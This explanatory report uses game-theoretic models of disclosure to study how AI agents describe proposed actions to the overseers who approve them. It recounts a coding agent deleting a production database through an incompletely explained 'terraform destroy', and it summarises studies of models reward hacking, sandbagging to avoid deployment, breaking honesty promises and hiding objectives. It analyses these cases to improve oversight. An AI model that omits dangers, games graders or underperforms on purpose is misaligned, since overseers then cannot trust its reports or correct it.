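# When an AI agent writes the summary its overseer approves

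## The approval decision and what the overseer sees

An AI agent is a software system, usually a language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many such systems pause before a risky step and ask a person for permission. That person seldom has the time or knowledge to investigate the step independently, so the decision depends largely on the agent's account of what it is about to do and why. Economists study the same situation as disclosure and persuasion, in which a sender who knows something describes it to a receiver who must decide. Here the sender is the agent, which proposes an action and gains from approval, and the receiver is the overseer, who approves or rejects the action. In this report, a description is anything the agent says about its proposal, and the record is the proposed action together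 with the logs of what the agent did.

On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, after his coding agent had explained a deletion to him in three sentences. He describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata. Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything listed there. The agent had advised keeping the new site's infrastructure separate from the platform's, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

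Grigorev's state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform on the new one started from an empty list and began to build everything a second time. He stopped it and told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied across an archive of the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent then said it could not continue with its current approach and would run "terraform destroy" instead. Since Terraform had created the resources, it said, removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". This looked logical to him, and he let the command run. He had not noticed that the agent had unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff recovered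 a snapshot a day later.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, and Grigorev blames himself for delegating Terraform commands at all. Both explanations are fair, but the last chance to prevent the loss came when he read three sentences and judged whether to step in. He chose not to stop a command rather than approving a formal request, but the judgment he had to make was the same. Nothing in his account suggests that the agent was trying to mislead him.

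### The order of moves

The decision has four steps: the agent learns the facts, the agent describes a proposal, the overseer approves or rejects it, and the action runs or does not. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, shows how software follows this order. When Claude wants to use a tool that needs permission, the program receives the tool's name and input. For a shell command, the input has fields for the command and a description, and Claude fills in both. Execution then pauses until the overseer answers, however long that takes. The guide's sample program prints the command and any description, and treats any reply other than "y" as a refusal. The overseer can also edit the command before it runs, or refuse and give a reason, in which case Claude may propose something else.

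The overseer often sees part of the record next to the description. How much this helps depends on the action. In Grigorev's case, the relevant part was the command "terraform destroy". Someone who understood that command perfectly would have known which operation was about to run but not what it would delete, because that depended on the contents of a file.

The agent knows more about its proposal than the overseer does because it did the work. It has read the files and run the queries, while the overseer knows her own priorities and roughly how often such proposals go wrong. Formal models usually simplify further by assuming that the agent knows exactly how good its proposal is. Grigorev's agent had replaced the state file itself, so it had access to the decisive fact, but an outside observer cannot tell whether it ever connected that fact with its consequence.

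The overseer wants good actions to go ahead and bad ones to stop, while in the simplest case, the agent tends to do whatever gets approval. Suppose a developer trains a model on many tasks and scores each attempt by whether a human reviewer accepted it. Training then strengthens whatever kinds of description tended to come before approval. Some descriptions win approval by informing the reviewer well and others by leaving out a detail that would have worried her, but both receive the same score. After enough rounds, the model may routinely omit worrying details without any plan to do so or awareness of it.

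This argument rests on how selection works, and the size of the effect in any particular system has to be measured. It also limits what the theory can predict, because economic models assume an agent that picks the best description for every set of facts, and training is unlikely to produce one. Their results therefore show the direction of the pressure better than they predict what a given AI system will write. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, follow the International AI Safety Report in making a related distinction between active loss of control, where an agent deliberately subverts human command, and passive loss of control, where people come to trust an agent more than they should or its decisions grow too complex or too numerous to review. Approval based on a misleading summary can be either kind.

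### Beliefs, thresholds and a running example

A small numerical example makes it possible to say how much a description helps or harms. It comes in two versions.

In the two-state version, 70% of the agent's proposals are safe and 30% are harmful. Approving a safe proposal is worth 1 to the overseer, approving a harmful one is worth −4, and rejecting is worth 0. Her prior, which is her belief before she hears anything about a proposal, is that it is safe with probability 70%. Approving on that basis has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so she rejects. If she believes a proposal is safe with probability p, the expected value of approving it is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, which is positive only when p is above her approval threshold of 80%.

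Her posterior is her belief after seeing evidence. An automated test might pass every safe proposal and half of the harmful ones. Out of 100 proposals, 70 safe and 15 harmful ones would pass. A pass raises her belief that a proposal is safe from 70% to 70/85, or about 82%. This is just over the threshold, so she approves all 85. Her gain is 70 − 60 = 10 per hundred proposals, or 0.1 each. With full information, she would approve the 70 safe proposals and reject the 30 harmful ones, for a gain of 0.7 each. The test takes her from approving nothing to approving 85% of proposals, but gives her only one seventh of the gain from full information. Careful overseers can therefore have a high approval rate even when their oversight adds little value.

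In the graded version, quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The overseer gets the quality minus 0.7 if she approves and 0 if she rejects. Average quality is 0.5, so approving blind is worth −0.2 and she again rejects. With full information, she approves the best 30% of proposals. These beat the threshold by 0.15 on average, so full information is worth 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 per proposal. With partial information, she approves if the quality she expects, given what she has learned, is above 0.7. If she knew only that a proposal was above 0.5, she would expect 0.75 and approve. A reliable signal of whether proposals are above 0.5 would be worth 0.025 per proposal, a little over half the value of full information. The two-state version suits questions about harm, and the graded one suits questions about vague or partial statements. The two versions use different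 units, so the 0.7 and the 0.045 are not comparable.

Unless stated otherwise, the agent gains 1 from any approval in both versions. The average gain per proposal under three simple rules is then as follows.

| Rule | Overseer, two-state | Agent, two-state | Overseer, graded | Agent, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve everything | −0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Approve with full information | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.045 | 0.3 |

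The agent would most like the overseer to approve everything, while the overseer would most like full information. But an uninformed overseer rejects everything, and both sides do better under full information than under blanket rejection. The agent can therefore gain from being believed, which requires that its descriptions carry some information.

The agent's best choice of what to say depends on how the overseer will read it, and her best way of reading it depends on what she expects the agent to say. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. The same situation can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Both versions of the example leave out the demands on the overseer's time and any habit she has of saying yes.

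### Four things an agent can do

An agent that gains from approval can state a falsehood. For example, if Grigorev's agent had written that the state file listed only the duplicates, anyone who opened the file could have shown that this was false.

The summary can also leave something out. The agent's message did not mention the replaced state file. Grigorev could have confirmed that Terraform had created the duplicates, as the agent said, and still not learned of the danger. An overseer who checks statements one at a time will catch false ones but miss omissions, unless she knows what a complete account would contain or infers something from what the summary doesn't mention.

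Framing, which is harder to pin down, means changing the overseer's judgment through wording or interpretation when no relevant fact is false or missing. "Cleaner and simpler" is partly framing, since it could lead the overseer to judge the command by its tidiness when what mattered was how much it would affect. But the message also omitted the change of state file. A pure case of framing would have disclosed that change and still presented the operation as routine housekeeping.

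Finally, the agent can choose a different proposal. Grigorev's agent moved from deleting resources it had identified to a single command that would delete whatever was on a list. Even an accurate, complete and neutral summary does not make a poor proposal better. In the running example, falsehoods, omissions and framing affect the overseer's belief about a given proposal, while a change of proposal alters the share of safe proposals, or the spread of quality, that she started from.

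### What recent models of AI oversight assume

Researchers have begun to model the interaction between an AI agent and a human overseer as a formal game. Two of the recent models leave out the agent's summary.

In the game that Overman and Bayati define, a fixed policy proposes an action. The agent then chooses to "play" (act on its own) or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". A review takes place only if the agent asks and the human oversees. The review receives the true proposed action and can keep it, replace it or shut the system down. The definition leaves open whether the human sees the action before choosing to review it, but the agent never describes anything. The main theorem covers games in which one shared function tracks both players' incentives and the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Under those conditions, if the agent gains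 by switching from asking to acting alone, the switch cannot leave the human worse off.

They also trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model on tool-use tasks, one as the agent and one in the role of the human. The agent learned to ask in 99.4% of risky situations and only 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human's reviews followed much the same pattern. However, both models read the same account of each situation, which the researchers had prepared in advance with the help of another model. In one task, which involves a smart lock and party guests, the account of the critical step states that the user gave no end time for the guests' access. An agent with a stake in the answer, writing its own account, might have said that it was about to give the guests access from 8 p.m., which is true but doesn't mention the missing end time.

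Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, comes closer to the approval decision because the human and the AI both see the proposed action, but only the AI knows its quality. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. The retrieval is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and minus 840 if a bracket is about to give way, and she initially puts the chance of a failing bracket at 30%. Approval has an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she trusts the robot and would want to intervene only if the probability of danger were above about 34%. The robot's sensors have found a failing bracket. But asking for oversight carries a penalty of 100, and if the operator does not treat a request as evidence of danger, it will not change her mind, so the robot does not ask and the stack collapses.

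Both strategies in this story are best replies to each other, so the bad outcome is an equilibrium. The same game has a better equilibrium, in which the robot asks only when it has found a danger and the operator understands this. A request then raises her belief that there is a danger from 30% to 100%, and she stops the retrieval. Tong attributes the difference to "non-credible communication" and recommends interfaces that keep requests rare enough to be informative.

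The operator starts with the same 70% belief in safety as the overseer in the two-state example, but her threshold for approval is about 66%, while the overseer's is 80%. She therefore approves unless the robot persuades her not to, whereas the overseer refuses unless the agent makes a convincing case for approval. Tong's two players also share one reward, so the robot could never gain by presenting a dangerous retrieval as safe. The only difficulty is getting the operator to heed a warning, whereas it is doubtful that an agent that gains from every approval would give a warning at all.

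Tong applies the example to software. A chief executive without technical training supervises a coding agent that proposes to refactor the authentication module, and the agent has found that the change will expose a hidden bug and cause login failures. In the model, both of them see the proposal. Only the agent knows about the bug, and only the executive knows whether she values reliability over performance. But in an actual company, "refactor the authentication module" is the agent's summary of what may be hundreds of lines of edits, and the executive would be approving those edits based on the summary.

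## Claims the overseer cannot check at the time

The executive in Tong's example reads "refactor the authentication module" and cannot check this description before she answers. Economists call such a statement cheap talk because the agent can make it without giving anything up, whether or not it is true. It differs from a statement backed by evidence, which the agent could make only if it were true. An unchecked claim can still inform the overseer if the agent has some reason to say different things about different proposals.

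### Praise from an agent that always wants approval

In the two-state example, suppose the agent can call a proposal "routine" or "risky", and the overseer is more likely to approve after "routine". An agent that gains 1 from any approval will then call every proposal routine, the 70 safe ones and the 30 harmful ones. Reading "routine" therefore leaves her belief that a proposal is safe at 70%, below her 80% threshold for approval, so she should reject it.

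Giving the agent more messages to choose from doesn't help, as Guo and Shmaya (2021) explain in *Costly miscalibration*. The agent uses only the messages that give it the best chance of approval. If that chance is above zero, the overseer must believe after each of these messages that the proposal is at least 80% likely to be safe. But her beliefs after the messages must average out to the 70% she started with, which is impossible if each is at least 80%, so the chance of approval must be zero.

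She therefore rejects every proposal, and an agent with a safe one has no credible way to tell her it is safe. An overseer who believed "routine" would do worse, because she would approve all 100 proposals and lose 0.5 on each.

### An agent with a bar of its own

The result changes if the agent does not gain from every approval. In the graded example, suppose the agent gains when the overseer approves a proposal of quality above c and loses when she approves one below c. Training that also scored how approved tasks turned out might create this incentive. If the overseer follows its recommendations, the agent does best to recommend exactly the proposals above c. Their quality is spread evenly between c and 1, so she expects an average quality of (1 + c)/2, which reaches her threshold of 0.7 when c is at least 0.4.

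She then approves a share 1 − c of proposals and gains an average of (1 + c)/2 − 0.7 on each one she approves. Her average gain over all proposals is therefore 0.045 − (c − 0.7)²/2. Compared with full information, she loses half the square of the gap between the two bars, so she loses little when the bars are close. Out of a possible 0.045, she gains 0.04 at c = 0.6, 0.025 at c = 0.5, and nothing at c = 0.4.

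With a bar of 0.3, the recommended proposals would average only 0.65, and she would reject them all. The agent cannot fix this by promising to recommend only proposals above 0.5, because once she believed the promise, it would also recommend a proposal of quality 0.35. She also has to know roughly where the bar is. If she believes it is 0.6 and it is really 0.2, she loses 0.08 per proposal by following the recommendations, twice what she expected to gain.

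Partial agreement also limits how precise a believable claim can be. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study a receiver who chooses a level instead of answering yes or no. Suppose the overseer decides what share of a company's servers should get a software change on the first day. The right share equals the quality of the change, which is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent always wants a share 0.05 higher than the right one. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the share chosen and the share it wanted.

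If the overseer believed exact figures, the agent would add 0.05 to each. Crawford and Sobel prove that in equilibrium the agent in effect reports only which of several intervals the quality falls in. With a bias of 0.05 there can be three intervals, with cuts at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the overseer answers with the midpoints, about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. For a change at the first cut, the agent would like a share of about 0.18, which is equally far from 0.07 and 0.30. For a slightly worse change, it prefers the lower report, because 0.30 would exceed the share it wants by more than 0.07 would fall short.

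Kartik (2008) works through this example in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* and gives the rule that each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, a difference of 0.2 here. A fourth interval would not fit on the scale. At a bias of 0.25 or more, only one interval remains, so the report conveys nothing. The reports are most precise about poor changes and least precise about good ones, since the top interval covers more than half the scale.

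These three reports cut the overseer's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. If she let the agent set the share, the error would be 0.0025. Kartik cites a finding by the economist Wouter Dessein that, in this example, handing over the decision is better for the overseer than cheap talk whenever cheap talk can convey any information. An overseer who answers yes or no and follows every recommendation has in effect already handed over the decision.

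### Why a ranking can be credible

Even an agent that wants every proposal approved may be believable when it compares its own proposals. Suppose it offers two ways of doing the same job, with independent qualities drawn as in the graded example, and the overseer can approve at most one. The agent gains 1 whichever she picks. Praising one makes the other look worse, so the agent gains nothing by recommending the worse one.

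Hearing which of two proposals is better raises the overseer's estimate of that one from 0.5 to about 0.67 and lowers her estimate of the other to about 0.33. The higher estimate is still just short of her threshold, so she rejects both. If the agent ranks three proposals, the best has an expected quality of 0.75, and she approves it. She gains 0.05 for each set of three, compared with about 0.11 if she had full information. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, point out that changing a receiver's estimate may not change what she does. They also study a seller who has several products and doesn't care which one a customer buys, and show that the seller can do no better with cheap talk than to name the best one.

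Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, prove that some informative comparison is credible even when the agent cares more about one proposal than the other. Each possible combination of the two proposals' qualities can be drawn as a point in a square, with a line dividing the square in two. The agent reports which side the true point is on. If it prefers the overseer to hear one report, gradually rotating the line half a turn about a fixed point swaps the two sides and reverses that preference. At some angle in between, both reports are equally good for the agent, so it has no reason to lie.

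An adviser that favours one option gives a less informative comparison. Lipnowski and Ravid imagine a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good, with even odds. The think tank gets 2 if he adopts the second reform, 1 if he adopts the first and 0 if he does nothing, and he needs to be at least 75% sure a reform is good to adopt it. Honest advice would not last, because the think tank would get more by always recommending the second reform. In the best equilibrium for the think tank, it recommends the second reform whenever that one is good and a third of the time when it is bad. After that recommendation, the lawmaker is exactly 75% sure the second reform is good, and he adopts it half the time. Making this recommendation less reliable keeps the think tank's advice believable, because it now gets 1 on average from recommending either reform.

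All this requires the overseer to know what the agent wants. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) recounts Diehl and Kuzmics's result that none of the informative equilibria in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's setting survives slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences. Chakraborty and Harbaugh defend a weaker kind of robustness, in which the overseer still learns something if the agent is unlikely enough to have unexpected preferences. Developers shape an AI agent's preferences indirectly through training, so the uncertainty about them is rarely slight.

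If the overseer can reject every proposal, and the proposals look different in advance, the agent may also have a reason not to recommend the best one. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) considers an adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about which option is best but is keener than she is to see one adopted. If the adviser always named the best option, she would find some recommendations less reassuring than others and would sometimes reject them. The adviser therefore leans towards options she is likely to accept. For the same reason, a coding agent might recommend a familiar library over a better but obscure one. It could also pad the list with poor alternatives, and then ranking first would be little evidence that an option is good.

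### Audits and exaggeration

The overseer can often go back and check claims that she could not check when she approved a proposal. In the two-state example, an agent with a harmful proposal gains 1 by passing it off as safe. If she audits a fraction of claims and punishes the false ones, the agent does at least as well by telling the truth when the audit probability times the penalty is at least 1. If she audits one claim in ten, the penalty must be at least 10. She can then believe the agent, approve the 70 safe proposals in every hundred, and get the full-information gain of 0.7 per proposal, before deducting for the seven audits per hundred proposals.

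Auditors make mistakes, though. Suppose they catch 90% of the false claims they check but also judge 20% of the true ones false. If they audit one claim in ten, the penalty now has to be about 11, and an honest agent loses 0.22 in expected penalties on every safe proposal it describes as safe. If the penalty were above 50, the agent would do better to stop vouching for proposals altogether.

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) describes a small test in which language models judged a reporter against a verified record. The models caught dishonest reporters but also judged some honest ones dishonest, and irrelevant details of the prompt affected how often they made this mistake. The models had to answer in a single token, roughly one word, and might clear more honest reporters if they could reason first. Developers who use one model to audit another should measure how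 often it misses dishonest reporters and how often it wrongly accuses honest ones before they set a penalty.

Penalties too small to stop lying can still make claims informative. Kartik returns to the example in which the overseer picks a level and adds a penalty for lying, which might come from random audits, the effort of faking evidence or a dislike of lying. Suppose the agent loses a quarter of the square of any exaggeration. With the same bias of 0.05, his formulas give an equilibrium in which the agent claims 0.48 for a change of quality 0.3 and 0.80 for one of quality 0.6. The overseer knows the pattern and infers both qualities correctly. The agent keeps exaggerating because she would read a truthful claim of 0.6 as a quality of about 0.41. Above a quality of about 0.8, the agent always claims 1, the top of the scale, so she can tell only that the quality is between about 0.8 and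 1.

| How the overseer sets the share | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.083 |
| Cheap talk, three intervals | 0.016 |
| The agent decides | 0.0025 |
| Claims with the lying cost above | 0.0007 |

Even this mild penalty makes the agent's claims more useful to the overseer than letting the agent decide, provided she knows how much to discount them. An overseer new to the agent would accept a reported 0.80 without discounting it.

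Guo and Shmaya instead penalize the agent for the gap between the probabilities it states and how often its statements come true. An outsider can measure this gap without seeing how the agent works. The property website Redfin labelled homes "hot" if it gave them at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 such homes around Chicago, and 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time.

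As Kartik's cost of lying rises, the agent's claims approach the truth about each proposal. Guo and Shmaya's cost, by contrast, penalizes inaccuracy on average, which an agent can avoid while still mixing harmful proposals with safe ones. In the two-state example, their result lets the agent label 87.5 of every 100 proposals "80% likely to be safe": all 70 safe ones and 17.5 harmful ones. The label is accurate because 80% of those proposals are safe. If the cost of inaccuracy is high enough, the overseer approves all 87.5, gaining 70 on the safe ones and losing 70 on the harmful ones. If the cost is lower, she approves only some of them, since approving more would tempt the agent to apply the label too broadly. Either way, she is no better off than if she had rejected everything. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that an agent's descriptions help the person reading them.

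### Reputation in repeated play

An agent that makes many proposals to the same overseer can lose her trust if it lies, and nobody has to impose this penalty. Suppose she believes the agent until she catches it in a lie, then never believes it again. An honest agent earns 0.7 per proposal on average, so an agent that is caught loses 0.7 for each proposal still to come. Expecting two more proposals is enough to keep the agent honest if every lie comes to light, but it has to expect about 15 if only one lie in ten does. The agent must also never know that a proposal is its last, since it would then have no future earnings to lose.

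Formal results on repeated cheap talk tend to need strong assumptions about what each side learns afterwards. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), for example, assumes that both players can essentially observe each other's full strategy after every round. Under that assumption, an overseer would know even what the agent would have said about proposals that never came up.

An AI agent may also start each session with no memory of the last one, and its developer may replace it within months. The developer has the lasting reputation and can lose customers if the agent's descriptions prove unreliable. That gives the developer a reason to train the agent to be honest, but this incentive affects what the agent writes only through the training.

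### What a penalty is for an AI model

A fine or a lost job deters a person from lying only if she expects it. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a lower score in training, which changes the model's behavior even if the model doesn't expect it. But a grader can lower the score only for falsehoods it detects.

Some models appear to act on beliefs about how they will be graded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set stated the reverse. They then gave the copies a coding task that the copies could complete only by breaking an explicit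 promise to be honest.

A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version therefore behaved much like a deterred agent, which gives some reason to think that a developer could discourage false claims by convincing a model that audits punish them. But the same model might well lie wherever it expects no audit. OpenAI had not yet trained these versions for safety, so the result is better evidence of what reinforcement learning can produce than of how released models behave.

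### Confessions

A developer can try to remove the gain from lying instead of raising the penalty for it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. A system message asks for the confession, in which the model lists the instructions its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on the task and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for honesty.

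OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour such as cheating on tests or ignoring instructions. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI found that most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion. However, the tests put less pressure on the model to lie about misbehaviour than to misbehave in the first place, so they provide little evidence about how a model would behave if it had a strong reason to hide something.

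A model can also fool the reward model that grades its confessions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty should still be the better strategy because it is easier. For example, a model with a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader will cheat. It might have the same 50% chance of tricking the confession grader. But showing how it cheated is simple, and if an honest confession convinces the grader more than half the time, confessing earns a higher expected reward than lying.

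In one experiment that supports this, OpenAI's researchers trained a model to write sentences of set lengths, using a weak grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", whatever the real count was. The weak grader's judgements of the main answers got worse as training went on. The same grader scored the confessions, yet the model came to admit its failures nearly 100% of the time. The argument is strongest here because the cheating was deliberate and easy to point out, whereas a model can't confess to an omission it never recognised as important.

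Barak and colleagues also report results from a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that the misbehaviour had broken an instruction. Results improved on most tests but apparently declined on a test of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under the limit. An overseer would need to know the reason, since wrong answers alone could be honest mistakes. The researchers add that a confession may include only the information its format calls for. In many of their comparisons, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

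*Spilling the Beans* (Li and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about models that are inclined to lie. The researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes, then questioned them about hidden objectives. A model without this training lied when questioned. Questioning exposed hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1 for the trained models and 0 for the model without the training. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Questioning the trained models also recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, so a model could admit to having an objective and still leave out most of the details.

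Confession training changes the same weights (numerical parameters) that produce the model's ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter cannot alter the main model's behaviour. But the reporter still learns only from the cases its trainers think to include.

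Neither design settles how to use confessions for approval. OpenAI's confessions come after the answer, and the company says they are meant to reveal misbehaviour, not to prevent it. A developer could ask for the same kind of report before an action runs and reward it only for honesty. But an overseer who reads that a proposal is dangerous will reject it. If the developer also trains the agent on how often its proposals are approved, reporting the danger lowers that score, and the agent again gains by leaving it out. To keep the rewards separate, the developer would have to ensure that rejections based on the report never count against the agent in training.

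## Checkable statements and what silence should mean

An overseer can deter the agent from leaving out a danger if she knows that it could have proved its proposal safe had the proposal been safe. A checkable statement is one the agent can make only if it is true, such as a list of the files a command will delete, produced by a trial run. Such a statement can still be vague. An agent whose proposal has a quality of 0.6 can prove that the quality is at least 0.4, or that it lies between 0.5 and 0.9, but not that it is at least 0.7. Because the agent can't lie in these statements, it can choose only how much to say, and saying nothing is the vaguest option.

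### How unraveling works

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why an agent in this position may end up revealing everything. Their argument, called unraveling, is easiest to follow if the overseer gives each proposal a budget from 0 to 1, equal to the quality she expects, instead of approving or rejecting it. The agent tries to get the largest budget it can, and it can freely prove any true statement about the quality.

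If agents stayed silent whatever the quality of their proposals, the average quality would be 0.5, so every proposal would get 0.5. An agent with a proposal above 0.5 would then do better to prove its quality. Once those agents do so, the remaining silent proposals average 0.25, and agents with proposals above 0.25 do better to prove theirs too. After nine rounds of this reasoning, a silent agent's proposal gets less than 0.001. The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If every agent with a proposal above 0.4 said "at least 0.4", each proposal would get 0.7. Agents with proposals above 0.7 would then prove something stronger, and the average among the rest would drop to 0.55 and keep falling towards 0.4.

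An agent and an overseer who both follow this reasoning can go straight to its conclusion. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, starts with the best proposal. An agent with that proposal cannot make the same statement as an agent with a worse one, because it would gain by proving that its proposal is the best. The same argument then applies to the second-best proposal, which is the best of those that remain, and so on down the scale.

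The only reading left is a skeptical one, in which the overseer assumes the lowest quality consistent with each statement. "At least 0.4" then earns the budget for a quality of 0.4. An agent with a quality of 0.6 therefore does best to prove that its quality is at least 0.6, which makes the overseer's pessimistic guess correct. The agent could also prove "exactly 0.6" and earn the same budget, so the wording can vary, but in every equilibrium each proposal gets the budget it would get if the overseer knew its quality.

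### What unraveling takes for granted

The argument rests on six premises, and real approval decisions can violate any of them.

| Premise | What goes wrong without it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer knows that the agent is informed | An agent with bad news can pretend it found nothing | Logs that show which checks the agent ran |
| Proof is free | Agents with poor proposals stay silent to save the cost | The overseer automates the proof or pays for it |
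| Every agent can prove how good its proposal is | Good proposals look the same as bad ones | Tests that only good proposals can pass |
| Every statement has a worst reading | However the overseer reads silence, some agent gains from it | A response to silence that every agent dislikes |
| The agent gains from every improvement in the overseer's belief | The best proposals have no reason to stand apart | A graded response, or a small reward for precision |
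| The overseer reads skeptically | Agents with poor proposals stay silent and she overrates them | A reading rule that she announces in advance |

The damage varies a good deal. If proof costs the agent 0.1 in the budget example, agents with proposals below 0.2 stay silent and receive 0.1, the average quality of their proposals, while the rest still speak. The damage is greater if the overseer always treats silence as a sign of average quality, because every agent with a proposal below 0.5 then stays silent and receives 0.5, twice the average quality of those proposals.

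Proof is often possible in only one direction. In Lipman's example, someone who can play the piano can prove it by playing, but someone who can't play has no way to prove that. One failing test proves that a program has a bug, but passing tests rarely prove that it has none. Unraveling can still happen when agents can't prove everything. In the budget example, each agent only needs to be able to prove a lower limit on its proposal's quality, because no agent gains if the overseer underestimates its proposal.

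*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) gives a general condition for an equilibrium in which everyone reveals everything. It applies when the overseer attributes any unexpected statement to one particular type of agent. Every statement must have a worst case, meaning a type that could truthfully make the statement and that no other type able to make it would gain by imitating. Each type must also have some statement for which it is the worst case. For example, an agent with a quality of 0.6 is the worst case for the statement "at least 0.6".

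This can fail when agents have different preferences. Suppose the overseer sends database changes to a database specialist and network changes to a network specialist, and each agent would prefer the specialist less likely to find its mistakes. Whichever type of change she takes silence to mean, agents with the other type will stay silent to get the wrong specialist, so neither reading is the worst for every agent. She could instead send every unlabelled change to both specialists, which no agent would like.

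### Why a yes-or-no decision is different

In the graded example, where the overseer's approval threshold is 0.7, suppose that every agent with a quality of 0.4 or more proves only that its quality is at least 0.4. This is true of 60% of proposals, and their average quality is 0.7, which just meets her threshold, so she is willing to approve them all. With full information, she would approve only 30%. Compared with that case, the agent's gain per proposal doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, while hers falls from 0.045 to zero, the same as if she had rejected everything.

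Unraveling does not start here, because agents with the best proposals gain nothing by saying more. An agent whose proposal has a quality of 0.9 could prove it and raise the overseer's opinion, but she would approve the proposal anyway. In the budget example, the agents hurt by vagueness end it by disclosing more, but here vagueness does not hurt agents with good proposals.

*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) works out which outcomes are possible when the overseer has a fixed number of responses. If she makes a yes-or-no decision without randomizing, a set of approved proposals is an equilibrium outcome if and only if it meets two conditions. It must include every proposal she would definitely approve with full information, since the agent could otherwise prove that proposal's quality. The proposals in the set must also be good enough on average to justify approving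 them. In the graded example, she might therefore approve anything from 30% to 60% of proposals. The agent could not get more than 60% approved even if it could commit in advance to how it would describe them.

Adding a third response does not restore unraveling. In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) study a buyer who can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. An overseer's equivalent options might be to reject, allow a limited trial, or approve in full. Suppose she needs an expected quality of 0.5 to allow a trial and 0.75 to approve in full, and the agent values a trial half as much as full approval.

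In the agent's best equilibrium, it groups proposals of quality between 0.25 and 0.31 with those above 0.69, for an average of exactly 0.75. A second group, between 0.31 and 0.69, averages exactly 0.5. The agent earns 0.56 per proposal, against 0.375 under full information. A proposal of quality 0.3 therefore goes ahead in full, while one of quality 0.6 gets only a trial.

The problem arises only when quality has many gradations. In the two-state example, if an agent with a safe proposal can prove that it is safe, the only possible outcome is full information. An agent with a harmful proposal can conceal the harm only by staying silent. Even if every agent with a safe proposal also stayed silent, the overseer would know no more than she did at the start and would reject, so agents with safe proposals prove that they are safe.

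An overseer who approves by default is at greater risk, because the agent can get approval without proving anything. If the threshold in the graded example were 0.4 instead of 0.7, every agent could stay silent and she would approve every proposal, since they average 0.5. She would gain an average of 0.1 per proposal, compared with 0.18 if she had full information.

### An approval rule announced in advance

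The same game has a much better equilibrium for the overseer. If she reads "at least 0.4" as 0.4, she rejects it. Agents with quality above 0.7 then prove it, and she decides as she would with full information. Both equilibria are possible, so the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. If she approves vague statements because they are favourable on average, training that rewards approval will produce more of them.

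She can settle the matter by announcing, before any proposal arrives, that she will approve only if the worst proposal consistent with the agent's statement would clear her threshold. An agent that believes this will prove that its proposal is above 0.7 whenever it can. Any agent that still says "at least 0.4" must have a proposal between 0.4 and 0.7. These average 0.55, so even an overseer who is not pessimistic should reject them, and she has no reason to break the rule once the agent believes it.

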